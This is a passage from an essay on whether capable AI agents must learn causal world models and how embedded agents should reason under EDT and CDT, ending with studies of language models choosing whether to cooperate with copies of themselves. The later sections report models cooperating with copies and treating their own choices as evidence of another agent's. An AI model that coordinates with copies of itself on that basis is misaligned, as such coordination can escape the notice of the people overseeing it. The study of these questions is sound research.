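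Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can find low-regret decisions under such changes. Neither result guarantees that training will produce the model. No method could train a robust agent for the thermometer task from the past records alone, because they don't determine the direction of the arrow. Training would need further assumptions, or data from occasions when someone changed the room or the thermometer.

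The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that the term "world model" is misleading here. The theorem shows that an investigator can reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a component that it consults when deciding. Similarly, a person who chooses consistently among gambles behaves as if she were maximising a utility function, though she may never have calculated one. The objection is sound, so the theorem is best read as a claim about the information in the agent's policy.

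### An agent that changes nothing

In the example, the bet affects neither the room nor the thermometer. Richens and Everitt's proof requires a setup like this, in which the decision may affect the payoff directly but not through anything in the environment. Labelling a photograph usually meets this condition, while driving a car or moving a robot arm does not.

This restriction is surprising for a theorem about agents and causes, because it excludes every agent that acts on its surroundings. Somebody else cools the room and the agent only has to know what follows, so it needs causal knowledge without ever intervening on the variables it knows about. That fits Woodward's view that a causal relation doesn't depend on who acts, although the theorem still describes the agent's knowledge entirely in terms of what would happen if someone intervened.

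In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the restriction by proving that robust agents must learn the causal model even when their actions affect the environment. The algorithm in their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), requires its user to specify in advance which variables the decision directly affects. It recovers the probabilities for all the other variables but not for those, so it does not discover the agent's direct effects on its environment.

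### Goals that take many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long goals in a single environment must contain a model of that environment. For such agents, the result rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations.

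They consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of each probability P = P(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

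√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 30 per cent of the time. To achieve its goal, a robot raises one arm and then pushes the closed door 100 times. If it raised its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. Raising an arm only commits the robot to one of these conditions. An ideal robot will raise its right arm when r is 29 or less and its left arm when r is 30 or more, because 30 is the median number of openings. The value of r at which its first movement changes therefore reveals that the probability is about 0.3.

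| Failure rate | Largest error for the door at depth 101 | At depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| 90% | 20.5 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough, but it can still be ignorant of rare events. If a push jams the door once in 1,000 attempts, the bound for a 10 per cent failure rate at depth 101 allows an error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the agent might treat jamming as impossible.

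Short-sighted agents don't need this kind of model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must reach in the very next step, we can learn nothing from its policy about the size of any particular transition probability. To open the door on the next move, a robot needs to know only whether pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It would push whether the probabilities were 30 and 20 per cent or 90 and 80. For longer goals, it has to compare the probability of opening the door with a number, such as 30 openings in 100 pushes.

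The guarantee depends on how well an agent performs on its worst goal, and real agents are likely to fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth n.

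The theorem also generally can't recover the direction of causation within a single step. Suppose the state consists of the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading, and both change in the same step. The transition probabilities specify how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action. Richens and colleagues point out that almost any such probabilities fit a causal arrow in either direction between the two equally well. An agent can plan perfectly with these probabilities for any goal within its environment and still not know what would happen if someone tampered with the thermometer.

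They conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, and they suggest ranking agents' abilities by the causal knowledge each requires. The difference depends partly on which actions the agent has. If it could warm the thermometer directly, its transition probabilities would show that the room stayed cold. An agent that could only switch on a heater would lack this evidence. The theorem assumes the direction of the arrow from an action to the next state, because the definition of a transition puts the action first.

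### Weakening the assumptions

Researchers call results of this kind selection theorems because they show what structure an agent must have if designers or evolution select it for good performance. Several selection theorems from 2026 need weaker assumptions.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent that does so still needs a model, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its behaviour would reveal nothing about the door.

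Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot may aim either for the door to open on the next push or for it to stay shut on the next three. If p is the probability of opening on each push, the robot should choose the three failures when (1 − p)³ is greater than p, which holds for p below about 0.318. If it makes that choice but prefers one opening to four failures, p must be between about 0.276 and 0.318.

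Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. Only the first move requires knowledge of the hidden probabilities. The result therefore depends heavily on how we state the goals. If they described only what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

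Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average one, but longer goals then don't remove all of the error. For one choice of constants in Nayebi's bound, an average shortfall of 2 per cent can add 3 percentage points to the average error at any goal depth. Nayebi also proves that, under partial observability, a capable agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions, as long as the tasks test those predictions.

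Nayebi gives the recovered probabilities a causal meaning by assuming that choosing an action is the same, or nearly the same, as intervening to set it, and adds any mismatch to the error. The game with the prize and the frog showed how much can depend on this assumption. The theorem also can't recover what would have happened on a particular occasion. For example, knowing that pushing and pulling each open a door half the time doesn't settle whether a pull would have worked on an occasion when a push failed.

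The Alignment Forum post also objects that in Richens and Everitt's theorem the agent learns about each intervention from outside the causal graph, whereas a real agent has to find out through its senses. Richens and Everitt had already argued that an agent that must work out a change for itself needs all the knowledge it would need if it were told about the change. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that are never told which environment they are in.

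Suppose a robot delivers parcels in two buildings with identical junctions, and must turn left in one building and right in the other. Let the correct turn be worth 1 more than the wrong one, let every good route pass through the junction, and ignore any discount for delay. If the robot falls short of the best possible value by at most 0.1 in each building, Yamin and colleagues' theorem implies that the probability distributions of its memory at the junction must differ by at least

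1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8,

where 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they don't overlap. The robot must remember something that tells the buildings apart, though this could be as simple as the colour of the entrance.

Yamin and colleagues add a strong condition to get from such a memory to a model of what actions do. The memory must be enough to estimate how well every available action would do on a range of one-step tests. They prove that a memory meeting this condition also yields approximate transition probabilities. This is less surprising than their result about the junction, because an agent that can make all those estimates already has something close to a transition model.

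### One structure, or one set of interventions?

These theorems can support realism about causal direction. Agents with different designs, training and payoffs must arrive at the same causal graph if they are robust enough and their payoffs depend on the same variables. Nayebi similarly proves that, under some further assumptions, agents whose average regret approaches zero must draw the same distinctions, apart from relabelling. Mistakes have consequences here, as they did for the machines that fired particles at a hill, because an agent with the wrong graph would lose money on its bets. The simplest explanation for this agreement is that the graph describes something that existed before any of the agents.

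The perspectivalist can accept every theorem and hold that these agents agree because they all face the same interventions. Richens and Everitt assume that the environment has a true causal graph, relying on Reichenbach's principle that every correlation has a causal explanation. They also require agents to be robust to a fixed family of interventions on that graph. A theorem with these premises can't show that the graph would have been the same for agents who faced different interventions.

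Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because anyone can state them without knowing the graph. But someone can state an intervention without knowing which action carries it out. Anna and Ben drew opposite arrows between the blue and red balls in an urn because they had different elementary actions. Suppose an agent that bets on the urn's contents hears that someone has added one to the number of blue balls. If Anna did so by exchanging a red ball for a blue one, there is now one fewer red ball. If Ben did so by putting in an extra blue ball, the number of red balls hasn't changed. Each action is a local intervention on blue in that player's own graph. An agent robust to Anna's changes would contain an arrow from blue to red, and an agent robust to Ben's would contain the opposite arrow, as the theorem requires.

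We would have to vary the actions available to agents to tell the two readings apart. Researchers could train agents with different sets of actions in the same simulated environment, extract a causal model from each, and try to combine the models. The realist should expect one larger model to account for all the results without reversing any arrow it retains from the individual models. The perspectivalist should expect some reversals to remain no matter how much detail the larger model includes.

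In the urn example, an agent that had to cope with both players' changes couldn't rely on either arrow between blue and red. It would need the larger model, which tracks exchanges, added red balls and added blue balls separately, with arrows from each to the totals. Anna and Ben could both accept that model. So the realist reading is right about the moves and their results, and the perspectival reading is right about the arrow between the two totals.

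More detail wouldn't settle the dispute about time, because the theorems about goals all describe an agent that knows its past and acts to reach later states. One of Price's reversed creatures could satisfy the same definitions with "earlier" and "later" swapped. If it were capable enough, its policy would determine a model that ran from what we call later states to earlier ones. So agreement among agents that share our direction in time isn't evidence against Price.

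The theorems do help clarify what would count as such evidence, because they apply only to agents that reliably succeed. In a smoky room, a creature trying to bring about what we call an earlier state by adjusting a later one would usually fail, because small changes to the later state would disrupt the whole history. If no agent could reach long goals against the local entropy gradient, then agents could succeed reliably in only one direction, for a physical reason. On the trolley's frictionless track, where either end determines the other equally simply, a human and a reversed creature might both succeed, and each would then contain a model that ran in its own direction.

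## How should an AI agent reason when its actions are correlated with its past?

The theorems about capable agents treat an action as an input to the environment that nothing in the environment helps to produce. But an embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its actions have causes in that world. An AI system's actions result from its code, training, memory and latest observations. Other systems may run the same code, and people may have examined it. The system's action can therefore carry information about things that the action does not influence.

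Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that standard causal models leave out what causes an intervention. In a causal graph, an intervention is exogenous, meaning that nothing in the modelled system causes it, and presumably the causal model itself doesn't either. Yet experimenters choose interventions because of the models they hold. For example, a child who suspects that a switch works a toy will try the switch.

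Yiu and colleagues hope to use empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes, to connect causal models with learning from one's own actions. If an agent presses a switch half the time and a lamp always responds, the mutual information is 1 bit, but it is 0 if the switch is broken. They argue that learning what causes what increases an agent's empowerment, and that seeking empowerment helps the agent learn causal relationships.

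This works only if the agent's actions resemble interventions. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box half the time, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The mutual information between the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box is about 0.53 bits, even though the predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose. Yiu and colleagues say that real actions often serve as interventions, though they are not identical to ideal ones. That seems right. The code that moves a robot's arm usually affects the cup on the table only through the arm's movement, so treating the movement as uncaused does no harm. Problems arise when whatever causes an action also affects the outcome in another way.

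### Copies, predictors and earlier choices

Such correlations can arise between copies of a model. A company may run thousands of instances of one model, and two of them may meet as buyer and seller. Whatever leads one to make a low offer will probably lead the other to do the same. Correlations can also arise when predictors have read the agent's code, or tested the agent beforehand, and acted on what they found.

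An agent's own earlier choices are a third source of correlation. Suppose an agent keeps no memory between sessions and decides each evening whether to write notes in a folder for the next day. The same policy (its rule for choosing actions) produces each decision, so writing notes tonight is evidence that it wrote them last night. If it hasn't yet opened the folder, deciding to write would be good news, because it would mean last night's notes are probably there. But it would be odd to write tonight's notes for that reason, and once the agent opens the folder, tonight's decision is no further evidence about last night's.

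In all these cases, the policy is a confounder because it influences the agent's action as well as the copy's action, the forecast or the earlier choice. The operation do(action) deletes the arrow from the policy to the action and leaves everything else as it was. An engineer who edits the code before anyone copies or examines it changes the action and these other variables together. As with Anna and Ben's urn, the question is which variable a decision sets. In causal decision theory (CDT), a decision sets only this agent's action. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, it sets the output of the agent's decision procedure everywhere it runs.

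### Playing against a twin

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the answer matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose that an agent plays against a twin, which makes the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives

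V(cooperate) = 3q

V(defect) = 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, so when q is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. CDT instead gives the twin a fixed probability p of cooperating:

U(cooperate) = 3p

U(defect) = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is, so two exact copies that follow CDT both defect and get 1 each. Two that follow EDT both cooperate and get 3 each. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can reply that each of the cooperators would have got 5 by defecting alone. The reply is weaker here, because if the copies are exact and have the same information, neither ever defects alone.

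Sharing code does not guarantee a high q. Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of probabilities. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same prompt, and each cooperates with probability 0.6, using its own random numbers. They match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. If the agent knows this probability, its own choice gives it no evidence about its twin's, because the twin will cooperate with probability 0.6 either way. Its choice is evidence only if it doesn't know the probability, or if the copies share something else that it can't see, such as their random numbers.

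### Decisions in sequence

Most discussions of EDT and CDT concern a single choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended both theories to an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. A hidden state s, such as a predictor's forecast, may influence the agent's actions as well as its observations. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the next observation. EDT predicts

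P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a),

while CDT predicts

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a).

The only difference is whether the next action changes the agent's beliefs about s.

EDT also has a second version, in which the agent treats its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Suppose that 20 per cent of people have it, and that 90 per cent of them would stroke a kitten, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. An agent has an even chance of meeting a kitten later, and must decide now whether to pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If only the next action counts as evidence, its probability of having the parasite is still 20 per cent when it makes this decision. But suppose it takes into account that it would leave any kitten alone. Someone with the parasite has a 55 per cent chance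 of acting in line with that policy, because half of them meet no kitten and a tenth of the rest leave it alone. For someone without it, the figure is 95 per cent. The probability of infection falls to

(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13.

In Everitt and colleagues' version of the story, this reassurance is enough to make the agent skip the doctor. Causal decision theory (CDT) has only one version, because intervening on a future action provides no evidence about the present.

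| Problem | EDT, next action | EDT, whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| The same, with a contract on offer | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| The same, with a chance to look inside | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | doesn't mind, both boxes |
| Kitten | leaves it alone | leaves it alone | strokes it |
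| Kitten, with a doctor available | sees doctor, leaves it alone | no doctor, leaves it alone | sees doctor, strokes it |

The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A CDT agent will sign if the predictor has not yet made the forecast, because signing gives the agent a reason to take one box and so influences the forecast. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent expects $900,000 − $300,000 = $600,000 with the contract and $101,000 without it. An EDT agent takes one box without a contract, so it expects $900,000.

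Letting the agent look inside the opaque box before it chooses exposes a weakness in EDT. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it would take both boxes. A good predictor would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. The agent therefore prefers not to look, even though looking is free. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its agents end up with more utility. By that standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the kitten problem, and they conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

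Their formulas also resolve an apparent conflict with the treatment of self-delusion. In both theories, h includes the agent's past actions, which the agent treats as evidence about s, so a CDT agent that has just taken both boxes will expect the opaque one to be empty. Yet Ortega and colleagues say that a model should treat its past actions as interventions. The advice differs because the probabilities describe different agents' choices. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the hidden state affects its own choices, whereas the model that played the game with the prize and the frog used probabilities for the expert's choices. If it had used the correct probabilities for its own choices, which were 50 per cent for each box wherever the prize was, conditioning on its choice would not have changed its beliefs.

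CDT's advice also depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. We could describe Newcomb's problem without a hidden state, by saying that an agent who takes one box then has a 90 per cent chance of finding a million dollars in it. This description gives the same probabilities for everything the agent can observe, so EDT's advice doesn't change. But CDT now recommends taking one box, because there is no hidden state to hold fixed. As with A and B, the records fit both descriptions, so somebody has to supply the causal structure.

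### An agent that predicts its own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that learns how its own actions are related to the rest of the world. The agent considers many "universes", each of which is a complete hypothesis about how it and everything around it behave. It gives each universe λ a weight w, and writes ρ for the weighted average of their predictions. The agent updates the weights twice in each step, once after acting and once after observing the result:

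w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

An ordinary Bayesian agent makes only the second update. The first lets the agent treat its action as evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents. To decide, the agent supposes that it takes each action in turn, updates on that supposition, and chooses the action with the best predicted results. This is the next-action version of EDT.

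Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for preferring evidential decision theory to causal decision theory (CDT). It allows new forms of cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. The second reason is true, but models that only condition on their actions are also the ones prone to self-delusion.

The agent's action is informative because agents can be functionally similar. They may share an origin, as two instances of one model do, or have found similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues show how an agent could learn this from experience. Two copies play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being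 a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a large pool.

Suppose that both have defected in every round so far, and that a policy from the pool would do this with probability m. Two copies would produce this history with probability m, and two independent players with probability m². The probability that the other player is a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

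With these payoffs, it is best to cooperate once the probability of facing a copy exceeds one half. Suppose α is 10 per cent and policies in the pool defect half the time in the early rounds. The probability is about 47 per cent after three rounds and 64 per cent after four, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round. But if a fifth of the policies in the pool always defect, m never falls below 0.2, so the probability never rises above 36 per cent and the agents defect for ever.

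The two agents are exact copies in both cases, so what they end up doing depends on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. A large α is a reasonable starting point, but it could also lead an agent to cooperate with a stranger that happened to act like it for a while. The example doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because a CDT agent could learn from the same history that it was facing a copy and still defect.

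### Learning from a predictor

When others predict what an agent will do, the agent may never find the best policy by trial and error. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), James Bell and three colleagues proved this in 2021 for agents that learn the value of each action, showing that they can settle only on ratifiable policies. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better given that the agent is following it.

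A version of Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes shows why. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take one box. Let the agent take one box with probability p. Suppose the predictor knows p but can't foresee the random draw that decides each choice, so it fills the box with probability p. On average, the agent gets

10p from taking one box, and 10p + 1 from taking both.

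Whatever p is, taking both boxes appears to be worth $1 more. The agent will therefore take both more and more often, until p is 0 and it earns $1 a round instead of the $10 it would have earned by always taking one box. If the predictor could also foresee each draw, the agent would find that one box pays $10 and two boxes pay $1, and it would learn to take one. The same learning method therefore leads to the choice CDT recommends when the predictor knows only p, and to the choice EDT recommends when it can also foresee the draw.

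Aryal and colleagues avoid this problem by having their agent compare whole policies. For some questions, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and judges each policy by the worst result that any of them predicts. It is designed this way because no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains itself, so the truth may lie outside all its hypotheses. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy for the prizes they used.

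This is weaker support for the approach than it appears. The researchers gave the agent the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. In each round, the simulated predictor made its forecast after reading the policy the agent had just chosen. The policy was therefore a cause of what was in the box, and a causal decision theorist allowed to choose a policy at that point would have chosen the same one. EDT and CDT disagree about what an agent should do when it chooses after the forecast.

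Judging by the worst case can also make an agent perform worse when the worst case is unlikely. In another of their tests, the better of two options was usually a trap that could cause a catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, the amount by which it fell short of the best policy, was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought traps were rare. When traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

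### Do language models cooperate with models like themselves?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They asked each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0 to 100. Without the statement about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

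With it, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random throughout. Each level had only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

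Whether a model should cooperate at 60 per cent similarity depends on what "similar" means. Many of the models assumed that the other agent would copy their choice with probability b and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50 per cent. If the figure is instead the probability q that the two choices match, as in the calculation for twins, cooperating is better only when 2q > q + 3(1 − q), or above 75 per cent. Kundu and colleagues adopt the first reading, and it predicts some of the results well. When they increased the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, the predicted threshold fell to 20 per cent, and several models began to cooperate at much lower similarity scores.

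The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Nearly all of it was about maximising their own points, and references to the other player reaching the same decision became more common as the score rose. Kundu and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to look more favourably on EDT.

However, the models' choices depended little on whether the score was evidence of anything. In some trials, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when it was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated such scores as noise, and when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated in roughly 25 per cent of trials and Gemma in roughly 67 per cent. Changing the wording from "similar" to "different", with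 the percentages reversed to match, made Claude defect at every level.

Kundu and colleagues then measured how similar pairs of models were by comparing their answers on standard tests, and had them play the game with those scores. When the scores came from how often the models agreed on a very hard knowledge test, the average payoff was 1.02, barely above the 1 for mutual defection. When each model judged the similarity itself by reading the other's answers and reasoning on the same test, the average rose to 1.62. The models had judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers were. This happened to help them as a group, but a model that cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini gets nothing, because GPT 5.4 mini defects whatever the score.

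### Telling evidence from delusion

A model that cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini because of a high similarity score makes the same kind of mistake as the model that was certain of finding the prize. Both treat their own choice as evidence of something unconnected to it. An agent that expects its exact copy to cooperate if it does is not making this mistake. To the agent, the two inferences look alike because in both it conditions on its own action.

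We can tell delusion from good evidence by comparing the agent's estimates with what happens when it makes its own choices. Let K be everything the agent knows before it acts, A its action and H the fact in question. We run the agent many times in situation K, let it choose in its usual way, and compare its estimate of P(H | K, A) with how often H is true in the runs where it chose A. In the game with the prize and the frog, the model's estimate is 100 per cent but the frequency is 50 per cent, so the model is deluded. With an exact copy that has the same information and the same random numbers, both are 100 per cent, so the evidence is good.

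It matters that the agent makes these choices itself. Suppose the agent and its twin are copies that share most of their random numbers, which neither can see. In 1,000 games, the agent cooperates 600 times, and its twin also cooperates in 540 of those games. The agent defects in the other 400, and its twin also defects in 360 of them. The agent's choice therefore predicts its twin's with 90 per cent accuracy. If a researcher instead overrides the agent's choice by tossing a coin, the twin will cooperate in about 58 per cent of games however the coin lands. This second experiment shows that the agent's action has no effect on its twin, but not that the agent was wrong to treat its own choices as evidence.

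So passing the test doesn't decide between EDT and CDT. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4 under EDT, which uses the 90 per cent figure. Under CDT, which uses the 58 per cent figure, they are worth 1.74 and 3.32. But supporters of both theories should want the agent to pass, because a causal decision theorist also needs accurate beliefs about what an action reveals once the agent has taken it.

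The test gives no information about actions the agent never takes, which is a serious limit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in, its predictions along the course of events it experiences will become accurate. Its beliefs about other courses of events can remain false indefinitely. For example, two agents that always cooperate may each believe that if it defected, the other would too. Nothing they observe will contradict this belief, even if the other would have cooperated regardless. Researchers could look for situations only slightly different from K in which the agent defects, but they would have to assume that the connection between the agents is the same there.

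### Does self-prediction remove the protection of deliberation?

Price argued that deliberating breaks the usual correlations between an act and its past. But it doesn't break a correlation that passes through the deliberation itself, however carefully the agent deliberates. An AI agent can face such correlations because its deliberation is a computation that someone else can copy or run in advance. People face them in Newcomb's problem too, but hardly anyone can run a person's deliberation beforehand, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model's.

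Liu and Price argued that people who are still deciding can't settle what they will do by forecasting it, but software doesn't have to work this way. Meulemans and colleagues' agent assigns a probability, ρ(a | h), to its own next action. In the basic version, the agent compares actions by what it expects to happen if it takes them, not by how likely it is to take them, so being 95 per cent sure that it will defect gives it no reason to defect. In other versions, the agent uses its self-model to predict what it will do later, much as people plan around their own habits.

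Certainty is more of a problem, because conditioning on an action a means dividing by ρ(a | h), which the agent can't do if ρ(a | h) is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action nonzero probability, and Meulemans and colleagues impose a similar condition. This supports a weak form of Levi's slogan, that an agent can predict its choice while deliberating as long as it doesn't rule out any of its options.

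As an agent gets to know itself better, however, its beliefs about the options it won't choose depend on how it distributes a very small probability. Suppose two twins are almost certain that both will cooperate. If they assign all of the remaining probability ε to both defecting, then one twin's defection would be conclusive evidence that the other defects too, so each should cooperate. If they instead divide ε between the two cases in which only one defects, a twin that defected would expect the other to cooperate, so each should defect. As ε shrinks towards zero, both sets of beliefs approach the same certainty that both cooperate, so an agent can't work out which set is right from its knowledge of what it will do.

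Language models show a cruder problem. In one trial at 100 per cent similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that defecting was the dominant choice for both players, so both would reason alike and defect. It then defected. Its prediction may well have been correct, but if the other agent really did reason identically, it would also have cooperated had Claude's reasoning led to cooperation. Claude treated its decision as settled before it had finished deliberating, which resembles the fallacy Joyce warned against of arguing from "I will probably do this" to "I should". A causal decision theorist would approve of the choice because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, not because both agents were going to defect.

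Engineers can also build the protection in. An earlier design called Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It learns about its policy only from its actions, and about the environment only from its observations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their own agent behaves like this kind of agent if it initially believes that its policy and its environment are independent. Such an agent would never infer from opening a box that the prize must be inside, but it would also defect against its exact copy. To avoid the delusion and still cooperate with its copy, an agent would need to treat its choices as correlated with its copy's but independent of where the prize is.
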